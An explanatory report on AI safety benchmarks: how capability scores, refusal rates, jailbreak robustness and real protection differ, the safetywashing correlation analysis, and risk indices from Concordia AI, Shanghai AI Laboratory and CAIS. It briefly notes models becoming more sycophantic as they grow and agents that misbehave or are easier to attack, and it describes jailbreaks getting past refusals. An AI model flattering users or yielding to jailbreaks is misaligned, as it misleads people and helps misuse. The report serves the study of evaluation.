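# Do AI safety benchmark scores keep pace with capability and reflect real protection? Evidence from cyber, biology, chemistry and manipulation

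## What capability tests, safety tests and safeguards each measure

AI safety benchmarks are standardised tests meant to show how safely an AI model behaves, for example whether it declines to help with a crime. Developers, academic groups and government institutes run them on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. They also run hazardous-capability benchmarks, which measure knowledge or skill that could help someone break into computer networks, make biological or chemical weapons, or manipulate people. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, companies and governments base some highly consequential release decisions partly on such results.

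Researchers disagree about whether safety scores rise with capability scores, and about whether a good safety score means better protection. Part of the disagreement arises because "safety" refers to at least four different quantities.

### Four quantities under one name

Hazardous capability is a model's ability to do dangerous tasks when no safeguards restrict it. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests the model declines, usually when the tester asks plainly. Robustness is how well refusals and filters hold up against people trying to defeat them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. Harm prevented is the real-world damage that safeguards avert, which no benchmark measures.

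An invented example shows how capability, refusal rates and real protection can differ. A town holds a treasure hunt every summer, and the organisers ask an AI company to keep its assistant from revealing where the treasure is. In testing, the assistant solves 95 of 100 old clues, so its capability is high. A tester asks for the location in a hundred ordinary wordings, and the assistant declines 99 times. The company then pays a keen puzzler to get the answer out of it by any means she likes, and she succeeds within the hour, which could not have been predicted from the 99 refusals. Whether this ruins the hunt also depends on what is already public. If the local newspaper has printed the location, the leak does no harm and the refusals protected nothing. A weaker assistant that attempts every clue and gets them all wrong would score zero for refusals and still leave the hunt intact.

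Real models also score differently on different measures. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats capability, adherence to the company's safety policies and robustness as separate things to measure. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. On a test of virology troubleshooting, it answered 52% of questions correctly, against 21.1% for human experts. Its refusal rate varied with the set of requests and the definition of refusal. It declined 64.6% of a set of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate among the 13 models the company compared. On the company's own, broader set of harmful requests, it refused or steered away from 88.9%. When the company gave it software tools and ten tasks about getting DNA sequences past the screening that suppliers use, it refused none of them, although the graders counted only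 an explicit unwillingness to proceed.

Public rankings called safety leaderboards also measure different things. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) points out that FAR.AI, a research organisation, emphasises how well safeguards withstand attacks, while the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades the practices of whole companies.

The longest step is the one from refusals to harm prevented. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity. As a modest repair they suggest weighting each refusal rate by how often people ask for that sort of content:

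exposure per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that seek the content

For example, Claude 3 Haiku, now an old model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful content. But hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the estimated exposure was about 1 query in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. Weighting refusal rates by how common the requests are suits everyday harms better than weapons, because very few people want a pathogen, those few may try many times, and one success matters more than the average result across everyone else's questions.

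### The bare model and the system around it

A model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus whatever the developer puts around it. Safeguards are all the measures meant to keep users from getting harmful help. In a commercial chatbot, they include refusal training, input and output filters, account checks, monitoring and access limits. All of these except refusal training, which changes the model itself, are added around the model.

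Capability testers often want a model with as few safeguards as possible. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by an association of large AI developers, describes versions with reduced safety restrictions that are kept only for testing. Developers use them because ordinary refusal training masks abilities that even people with few resources could reach through jailbreaks or a little extra training. Refusals also look like ignorance unless the test records them separately. Beam's virology test counted any answer that didn't match the key as wrong, whatever the reason. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model of that name, does report refusals separately for its test of hazardous knowledge, and they were rare. One comparison model declined 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other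 three models declined none.

Scores can change a great deal when a test covers the surrounding system instead of the model alone. A revised edition of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 69% of a set of hazardous chemistry questions on its own, and 43% inside a protective system called SciGuard. The experiment included an instruction to pick an answer at random whenever a question might involve something dangerous, so the 26-point drop reflects what the system would give out, not a loss of knowledge in the model. A person with direct access to GPT-4 would still get correct answers to 69% of the questions.

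The bare score is useful for judging the risk from someone who steals the model or strips out its refusals, while the system score is useful for judging what an ordinary customer can obtain. For open-weight models the distinction mostly disappears, because whoever downloads the model decides which filters to run, if any.

Much of the software around a model is scaffolding, code that helps the model use tools or split up a long task but does not necessarily protect anyone. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scaffolding accounts for 0.5% of the variation in safety scores on average, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Some of that larger share is presumably because some benchmarks are harder than others. Even so, someone who reads "92% safe" first needs to know which test produced the figure.

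Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The Forum makes a similar distinction between risk before and after mitigation, and capability tests mainly provide evidence about risk before mitigation. For risk after mitigation, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends safety cases, which are structured arguments about the deployed system. They combine benchmark results with adversarial testing, the record of past incidents and an explicit statement of residual risk. A refusal rate would be one piece of evidence in a safety case.

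### What a typical test looks like

The most widely used test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released publicly in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. Early copies of the paper give 4,157 questions, and later work gives 3,668. To avoid the most sensitive facts, the researchers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. According to the paper, a model with a low score probably lacks what it would need to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

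Laboratory troubleshooting tests are closer to practical work. The Virology Capabilities Test, on which Beam scored 52%, presents a problem that a working virologist might run into, with four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no others. Four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow more than a thousand, so guessing rarely succeeds. This is one reason why a score of 52% on this test and 80% on WMDP doesn't show that the model is weaker at virology.

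In cybersecurity the standard format is the capture-the-flag exercise, a puzzle in which the contestant must break through a defence to find a hidden piece of text. Most cyber evaluations test such isolated skills, as Bengio and colleagues note, and results depend heavily on difficulty. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a 2025 competition for secondary-school pupils but then solved none of the challenges in a professional one. Cyber ranges are meant to resemble real attacks more closely. They are simulated computer networks in which an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, must carry out an intrusion from initial access to the final objective.

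Refusal sets, by contrast, test whether a model declines to give an answer that the tester already knows. BioTIER, which supplied Beam's figure of 64.6%, contains 398 high-risk biology requests and 144 harmless ones, and three other models vote on whether each reply is a refusal. The harmless requests are there to detect over-refusal, which means declining legitimate questions. Without them, a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. Beam handled 97.2% of the harmless requests correctly.

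Tests of manipulation need human participants. Researchers typically record people's opinions before and after they talk with a model or read something it wrote. A control group reads text by a human or no text. These experiments measure persuasion, which is a change of belief through communication. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as changing what people believe or do without their full awareness, and a change in opinion alone does not show whether participants understood what was happening to them.

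Human participants also make it possible to measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available to them. An uplift study gives one group the model and another group, say, only a search engine. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero, and the company concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. But no group worked without a model, so the trial cannot show what either model adds to a web search. Even the comparison between the two models is loose, because the Kimi average rested almost entirely on one participant.

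### Which way is up, and when scores stop moving

A higher score can mean more danger or less, depending on the test and sometimes on who reports it. WMDP measures accuracy on hazardous questions, so a higher score indicates more danger. To compare many benchmarks, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reverses WMDP's scale so that higher means safer on every test. Because of this reversal, the −87.5% correlation it reports between "biosecurity" and general capability means that more capable models tend to know more about biological weapons.

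| Test | What the figure counts | A higher figure means |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, in its original form | correct answers | more hazardous knowledge |
| WMDP, as Ren and colleagues report it | the reverse of accuracy | less hazardous knowledge |
| Refusal set, harmful requests | requests declined | safer behaviour |
| BioTIER, harmless requests | requests answered | less over-refusal |
| Jailbreak test, attack success rate | attacks that work | weaker robustness |

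A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that so many models score near the top that it no longer distinguishes them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* reports scores of 86.4% and 86.3% for two older open models on the biology part of WMDP, each with a margin of error of nearly two points, so the test cannot rank them. Scores are sometimes close together even when they are well below the maximum, as when Reflection AI found five models between 60% and 61% on a test of work with human pathogens.

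When a test of hazardous knowledge is saturated, newer models may still be improving at things its questions don't cover, so a flat score doesn't show that the hazard has levelled off. Similarly, two models that both refuse 99% of a stock set of requests may differ enormously in how long an expert would take to get past their refusals. Developers usually respond by writing harder tests, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. These tests show the differences between models again, but their scores can't be compared with those from earlier years.

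### Three views of the evidence

One view is that many safety scores restate capability, rising as models get generally better, so a score can rise without any work on safety. Ren and colleagues track this pattern with a "capabilities correlation" across models. A second view is that capability is improving faster than safety. Its proponents cite risk indices, which combine a hazardous-capability score and a safety score into a single number. A third view is that safeguards scaled to capability are keeping risk down, because developers' own frameworks call for stronger protection once a model crosses a set threshold of dangerous ability.

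How capability tests, safety tests and safeguards relate to one another depends on several questions. Does a safety score still vary among models of equal general ability? Does a high refusal rate predict resistance to a determined attacker? Do safeguards that pass a developer's tests work as well in ordinary use? How much can a safeguard count for when users can download the model and remove the safeguard? Nobody has established, either, how large an increase in refusal rate would make up for a one-point gain on a virology test.

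## The view that many safety scores restate capability

Developers often present a higher score on a safety benchmark as progress on safety. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, is the best-known case against taking such claims at face value. It compared dozens of benchmarks across the open models available in 2024.

The word "safetywashing" predates the paper. Adam Scholl proposed it in a 2022 forum post, also called *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, where companies make themselves look kinder to the environment than they are. Ren and colleagues use it more narrowly, for presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else. They attribute the practice to habit as much as deceit. People tend to label whatever a safety team publishes as safety work, companies under public pressure want good news, and researchers describe their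 projects in terms that appeal to funders.

A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a post about the conduct of AI companies, objected that safetywashing, unlike greenwashing, has no standard to judge it by, because anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Ren and colleagues offer a standard for one part of the problem. They want researchers to aim for differential safety progress, meaning that safety improves relative to general capability. Training that makes a model harder to jailbreak without changing its mathematical ability would count, but a larger model that makes fewer factual mistakes and is also better at law, chess and programming would not.

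### How the capabilities correlation works

The method starts with a grid of scores, with one row for each model and one column for each capability test. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and twelve tests, which covered areas such as school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They standardised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate the rest.

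Next they had to turn twelve scores per model into one. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model:

capabilities score = sum over the twelve tests of (weight of the test × the model's standardised score)

This weighted sum is the first principal component. It captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, because models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others. Scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Tests that separate the models well get more weight. Adam Khoja, one of the researchers, expects a plain average would have given similar results, as he wrote in the discussion under the group's forum post about the paper, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024).

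The last step compares the capabilities scores with the scores on a safety benchmark, after reversing any scale on which a higher number means more danger. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and looks only at the order they put the models in. Take five invented models, ranked from 1 (best) to 5:

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference | Difference squared |
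|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. For n models without ties, the formula is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80% in the paper's notation. Two identical orders would give 100%, and two exactly opposite orders −100%. A figure near zero means that knowing how capable a model is tells you almost nothing about where it ranks for safety.

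As a check, Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model, in place of the capability tests. They could find or estimate this figure for 21 chat models. Most of the results hardly changed, so the high correlations don't depend on which twelve capability tests the researchers chose.

### Which scores rose with capability

To show what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Their own capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark whose correlation with general capability falls in that range is about as close to general capability as one capability test is to another. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below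 40% low.

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The table gives some of the results for chat models and for base models, which have been trained on text but not yet trained to act as assistants. A minus sign means that more capable models tended to score as less safe.

| Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral norms) | 82.2% | 70.3% |
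| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench (quality of replies in conversation) | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests made plainly | −18.2% | −65.5% |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| HarmBench, automated jailbreaks (TAP) | −42.8% | −78.7% |
| HarmBench, automated jailbreaks (GCG) | −28.4% | −61.5% |
| WMDP biology, reversed | −87.5% | −92.5% |
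| WMDP chemistry, reversed | −81.1% | −90.8% |
| WMDP cyber, reversed | −86.0% | −88.4% |

The first three rows are the main evidence for the safetywashing charge. MT-Bench uses another language model to grade replies in 80 conversations, and researchers used it to measure alignment with human preferences. People prefer competent answers, so a more competent model scores better. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions about things many people get wrong, and a model with more knowledge answers more of them correctly. A developer could raise either score by training a bigger model and describe the result as a safety improvement.

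Ren and colleagues illustrate this with BBQ, a test of social bias. It contains ambiguous questions, where a model may fall back on a stereotype, and a companion set in which the text supplies the answer. The companion set tests ordinary reading comprehension, and BBQ's designers presented it as a contrast to the ambiguous questions. It had a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous set. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported the companion set among the safety results for its Gemma models.

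Safety tests with similar names or rationales can have opposite correlations with capability. ANLI, an older test of resistance to adversarial inputs, uses language puzzles chosen because they fooled the models of its day. Its scores had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while jailbreak tests, which researchers also class as adversarial robustness, had negative correlations. Among ethics tests, scores for recognising moral norms rose with capability, but sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, got worse in more capable models (−66.8%). Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest a division between tests of knowledge and tests of behaviour, but they warn readers not to rely on it without measuring, and much of their paper criticises researchers who settle such questions by argument.

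### What this means for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation

The criticism of safetywashing applies mainly to general tests of alignment and truthfulness, which have little to do with misuse. A developer who cites a better TruthfulQA score gives no evidence about whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent.

In the WMDP tests, hazardous knowledge rose with general capability, nearly as steadily in chemistry and computer security as in biology. The safety score reverses the test result, so more hazardous knowledge gives a lower score, and the correlation with capability is strong but negative. In one sense WMDP therefore restates capability too, because a chat model's capability predicted its rank on the biology questions about as well as its rank on ETHICS. Ren and colleagues nonetheless regard WMDP as a poor tool for safetywashing, because scaling up a model lowers the reversed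 score, and a developer can raise it only by deliberately suppressing the knowledge.

The jailbreak results are weaker. With 26 models, chance alone would produce a rank correlation stronger than about 39%, positive or negative, one time in twenty. Two of the three jailbreak figures are smaller than that, and the third is barely larger. Even this threshold is lenient, because it treats the models as independent, and eight of the 26 are different sizes of the same model, Qwen-1.5. The figures are too weak to show that more capable chat models were easier to jailbreak, but they make it unlikely that jailbreak resistance was improving reliably as models grew, since that would have produced clearly positive correlations.

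A base model has had no training to refuse, so whether it produces harmful text depends largely on whether it can, and the weakest models look safe because they can't. Yu and colleagues make the same point about two generations of OpenAI's models: GPT-5 may get a worse safety verdict than GPT-2 because it can produce a weapon design and GPT-2 can't. The jailbreak correlations are accordingly strong among base models, between −61.5% and −79.2%, but less than half as strong among chat models in two of the three cases. Most likely, refusal training offset much of the danger added by greater capability, and developers did different amounts of it.

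HarmBench also sorts its requests by subject, so its results can be roughly matched to the separate risk domains. For biology and chemistry, the correlation among chat models was −9.3% for plain requests and between −14.1% and −26.3% under the three sets of jailbreaks. The correlations for cybercrime were slightly more negative, at −19.5% for plain requests and between −26.6% and −33.0% under jailbreaks. The study doesn't test manipulation, but its closest category, misinformation, had correlations of −38.7% for plain requests and as low as −56.8% under jailbreaks. Developers may have trained their models harder against weapons requests than against propaganda, but the data don't rule out other explanations, such as differences in how difficult the texts are to write.

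In 2024, "cyber safety" could rise or fall with capability depending on which part of CyberSecEval 2, another set of security tests, a developer chose to report. On one part, the rate of safe responses rose moderately with capability among chat models (a correlation of 40.4%) and fell slightly among base models (−19.6%). On another part, which measures how often a model suggests safe code, chat models' scores fell strongly with capability (−85.8%).

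The criticism from adamk and colleagues is limited to benchmarks that researchers try to do well on, which they call "hill-climbing" benchmarks. They exclude "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some threshold of ability. Many of the tests that developers run for weapons-related skills are diagnostic, so a close link with general capability is not a defect in them. If a model's skill at troubleshooting virus experiments rises with its other skills, the people deciding on its release need to know that. Refusal rates are closer to hill-climbing benchmarks, because developers train models to improve them.

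### Does a high correlation mean that a test measures capability?

Ren and colleagues write that a high correlation indicates that a benchmark probably measures capability and not a separate safety attribute. A correlation can't establish that. New cars, for example, are generally faster and safer in a collision than old ones because engineers worked on both, so crash-test scores can correlate with speed even though crash tests don't measure it.

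In the discussion of the forum post, a commenter called shash42 objected that more capable models tend to be newer and so may have had more safety work, which could make a score rise with capability. The commenter added that the correlation reflects how AI has developed so far more than it reflects the benchmark. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their strongest models, then even with the same questions, the reversed WMDP score might start to rise with capability.

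The choice of models matters for the same reason. Suppose a sixth model, F, joins the five in the worked example. F is the least capable of the six, but its developer has trained it so heavily to refuse that it ranks first for safety. The other models each move down one safety rank, the squared differences now add up to 34, and the correlation falls from 80% to about 3%, even though the benchmark hasn't changed. A similar thing happens with real models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

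Khoja accepted most of this. He replied that correlations don't establish cause, that they depend on the models and capability tests in the sample, and that nobody should expect them to persist for stronger models or for models trained with new safety techniques. He thought the method worked best among models produced with the same mix of training techniques. His claim in the discussion is more modest than the paper's. It treats the correlation as a first guess about which safety problems will remain as models grow, and a high correlation as only a reason to suspect that a benchmark measures capability.

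A more direct check would be to change a model's behaviour without changing its capability. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests doing this by giving a model different personality traits. If the model's safety score changes but its score on a general knowledge test doesn't, the safety test is probably measuring something besides capability.

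Some safety properties may really improve with scale. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is better for its users, whether the improvement came from a safety team or from more computing power. Ren and colleagues agree that this can happen, but argue that if truthfulness will improve anyway, safety researchers should leave it to the people building larger models and work on problems that scale won't solve. They call this a "bitter lesson", after an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to overtake cleverer ones that don't. They also hope for training methods that would tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that each new model would be safer automatically. If such methods worked for jailbreak resistance, a high correlation with capability in the table would be very good news.

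The argument combines a claim about measurement with a claim about where to put effort. The second is stronger because it holds even if the high-scoring tests are genuine, as long as some dangers shrink while others grow as models improve. The WMDP results are good evidence of dangers that grow. Ren and colleagues also conclude that a more capable model may be more truthful and still carry more risk overall, because it is also more useful to someone planning an attack.

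### What rank correlations leave out

The method uses only the models' rank order, so the result doesn't reflect how much their scores differ. If ten models scored between 98.1% and 98.6% on a refusal test, in perfect order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but a gain of half a percentage point could not be presented as a major advance. A commenter, nostalgebraist, suggested reporting either the spread of scores alongside the correlation or the slope, meaning how much the safety score rises with each step up in capability. Khoja agreed that the spread was the more natural way to express this. When scores hardly vary with capability, the effect of a deliberate safety measure can still be noticeable, even if the correlation is high.

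The sample is the larger limitation. All 26 chat models were open, and the newest dated from the first half of 2024. Ren and colleagues left out closed models mainly because they could not get the probabilities that those models assign to possible answers. GPT-4o's capabilities score, which they calculated separately, was clearly higher than that of every open model in the study. They also tested models without the added safeguards that many commercial systems now have. The work predates reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer and can use some of those steps to consider whether to refuse.

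It is hard to say in which direction these gaps would change the results. The original sample included models from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes strong correlations easy to find. Among today's leading systems, which are much closer in ability, each company's training choices might matter more. The correlations had already begun to change by 2024. adamk and colleagues note that TruthfulQA was less closely correlated with scale among weaker models, and they predicted that sycophancy would likewise begin to improve as models grew. Newer evidence on AI agents is still preliminary, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more.

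### Reporting the correlation and building better tests

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation and measure it again as training methods change. They advise developers not to claim a safety improvement based on a benchmark whose scores rise with capability. They prefer new benchmarks to be designed so that a model can't score better just by being more capable.

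A simpler remedy would be to compare safety methods on the same model, so that capability can't vary. Ren and colleagues doubt this would last, because they argue that developers will compare different models on any score that becomes popular, whatever its designers intended, as happened with BBQ. They would rather control for capability in the score itself, and give the example of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

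The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of the calibration error and a refinement term, p × (1 − p), where p is the share of answers the model gets right at a given level of confidence. Lower is better for both. A model that is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time has zero calibration error, and so does one that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. But the first gets a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated when it isn't. Among chat models, the correlation between accuracy and calibration was 95.5% when calibration was measured by the Brier score, and 20.1% when it was measured by calibration error alone.

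Misuse tests have a similar fault when they count a model as safe because it was too weak to do the harmful task. A benchmark could instead record incompetence separately and compare models only on tasks they can do. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) attempts this kind of separation for agents that operate phones. Across its eight models, general capability correlated at only 0.239 with its "conditional safety" score, but at 0.906 with another of its measures.

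A low correlation with capabilities does not guarantee that a safety benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would also have a correlation near zero. The low-correlation benchmarks in their study also do not measure a single property called safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused their data and found that many of these benchmarks barely correlated with one another, except for the three jailbreak tests, whose scores were strongly correlated.

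## The view that capability is outrunning safety

Among the models Ren and colleagues studied, the more capable ones had more hazardous knowledge but were not reliably more resistant to jailbreaks. Other researchers go further and conclude that dangerous abilities are growing faster than the protection against their misuse. They test this by scoring the same models on hazardous capability and safety, then comparing how much each has changed.

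Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, said in an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that advances are coming at a "much greater" pace than progress in managing the risks. He gave the example of hacking, where he thought models' ability to help attackers had increased far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. The report itself is more cautious, saying it is "unclear" whether current safeguards will work well enough for more capable systems, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

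Growth in capability is easier to document than growth in safety. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023. On average, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and later completed 50%. Showing that capability is growing faster than safety also requires safety scores for the same models and a way to put both on a common scale.

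### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety and governance, runs a monitoring platform that publishes a capability score and a safety score for every model in each area of risk. Concordia AI combines the two into a risk index, where a higher number is worse. The first report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

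The latest update sounds the most alarming. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". The headline for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, was more mixed. Safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety had stagnated for loss of control, the risk that AI systems act outside human control. Both headlines can be true, because a risk index can rise while safeguards improve if capability rises enough. But the August update followed the launch of version 2.0 of the platform, and new tests or a new scale can raise an index without the models changing, so the severalfold rise can't be treated as a simple continuation of the rises in 2025.

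Those earlier rises were much smaller. Over the year before the first report, the highest risk index any model had reached rose 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology and 17% for chemistry.

Capability rose most clearly in the cyber tests. The top score on WMDP's cyber questions went from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year, and the top score on a test of exploiting software flaws went from 55.4 to 91.7. On CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, it went from 25 to 40. In biology, four models outperformed human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and two outperformed them at planning cloning experiments. Scores on WMDP's chemistry questions rose only slightly and hardly differed between models.

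The safety results varied far more from model to model:

| Test | What it measures | Models scoring above 80% | Models at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | refusal of harmful biology requests | 40% | 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench, biology | refusal of harmful biology requests | 15% | 35% refused fewer than a fifth |
| SOSBench, chemistry | refusal of harmful chemistry requests | 30% | 25% refused fewer than two fifths |
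| StrongReject | resistance to 31 jailbreak methods | 40% | 20% scored below 60 |

These figures show weak safeguards at many developers. They also vary with the choice of test, as Beam's refusal rates did. Someone who used only SciKnowEval would have reported a considerably safer field than someone who used only SOSBench. The chemistry trend is the most useful result for judging whether capability is outrunning safety, and refusal rates there had barely improved over the year.

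Concordia AI also found that reasoning models scored far higher than other models for capability but about the same for safety. If the safety scores had only measured capability, the reasoning models should have scored higher on both. The result therefore counts against the first of the three views and in favour of the second, at least for the tests that Concordia AI used.

Most of the models on what Concordia AI calls the risk Pareto frontier were reasoning models. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 70 for safety, model B scores 60 and 50, and model C scores 55 and 75. A is on the frontier because no other model is more capable. B is also on it, because the only more capable model, A, is safer than B. C is not on it, because A is both more capable and less safe than C.

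Using the frontier avoids having to decide how many points of safety make up for a point of capability. However, the most capable model is always on the frontier, regardless of its safeguards, because no other model is more capable. Some reasoning models would therefore have been on it whatever their developers had done about safety.

The results for individual developers fit the view less well. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models included some of the highest scorers on the capability tests, yet both families had low risk indices throughout the year in every area. They were also the only families that consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject. The risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the year and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. These differences suggest that risk depends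 a lot on how much work a developer puts into safeguards.

### A diagonal line and an average of six tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has plotted models' safety against their capability in biology and chemistry. Its guiding principle, the "AI-45° Law", is that safety and capability should increase at the same rate, which would produce a 45-degree line on a plot. A model that gains 20 points of capability and 5 of safety would produce a much flatter line.

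The laboratory also sorts risks into three zones. Green allows routine deployment with continuous monitoring, yellow requires stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red requires suspension. In July 2025, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, although it wanted more detailed study of the threats before making a firmer claim. Its later work also covers persuasion, and found newer reasoning models considerably more persuasive than earlier ones. These results are not fully independent of Concordia AI's, because the two organisations wrote the underlying risk framework together.

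The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, publishes a different measure under the name "Risk Index". CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes it as the average of six tests for high-risk behaviour, scored from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One of the six measures refusals using requests from the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest index when the newsletter came out in late 2025, so the ranking doesn't include models released in 2026.

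Unlike Concordia AI's index, the CAIS index has no separate term for hazardous capability. A model could become much better at virology and keep the same score on the refusal test if it declined as many requests as before. The index can therefore show whether models are behaving better, but not whether the improvement is large enough to offset their new capabilities.

### How the formula can decide the verdict

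Concordia AI's summary of its first report gives the rises in the risk index but not the formula used to calculate it, so readers of the summary can't tell how much of the 38% rise in biology came from greater capability and how much from weaker safety. The choice of formula can also determine whether an index rises.

Take an invented model whose capability score goes from 60 to 80 in a year while its safety score goes from 80 to 85. Its safety shortfall, the distance from a perfect 100, shrinks from 20 to 15. One reasonable index multiplies capability by the shortfall, and another takes the mean of the two:

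product index = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

mean index = (capability + (100 − safety)) / 2

| | Capability | Safety | Shortfall | Product index | Mean index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 60 | 80 | 20 | 12 | 40 |
| This year | 80 | 85 | 15 | 12 | 47.5 |

The product index shows safety keeping pace with capability, but the mean index shows risk rising by almost a fifth. They differ because the product depends on proportional changes and the mean depends on changes in points. Capability grew by a third and the safety shortfall shrank by a quarter, so the product stayed the same (4/3 × 3/4 = 1). The mean rose because capability gained 20 points and safety gained only 5.

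The result also depends on the weights in the mean. If capability made up a fifth of the index and the shortfall four fifths, the model would score 28 in both years. The index rises between the two years if capability has more weight than that, and falls if it has less.

The 45-degree line leads to the same verdict as the equally weighted mean, because the mean index can also be written as

mean index = 50 − (safety − capability) / 2

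The model's safety score exceeded its capability score by 20 points last year and by 5 points this year. Anyone who judges models by their distance from the diagonal is therefore using the mean index, even if they don't calculate it.

The two indexes can also move in opposite directions. If capability again rises from 60 to 80 but safety rises from 98 to 99, the product index falls by a third, from 1.2 to 0.8, while the mean index rises from 31 to 40.5.

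Some of the newest models have safety scores in this range. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If the two models were equally capable, Gemini's risk score based on these figures would be about four times GPT's on a product index, but only about two points higher on a mean index.

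The product index handles extreme cases better than the mean index. A model that knows nothing dangerous and refuses nothing scores 0 on both capability and safety. Nobody could use it to build a weapon, and its product index is 0, but its mean index is 50. A model with perfect knowledge and perfect safeguards also has a product index of 0 and a mean index of 50. The mean rises with either capability or missing safeguards alone, although misuse of a model requires both.

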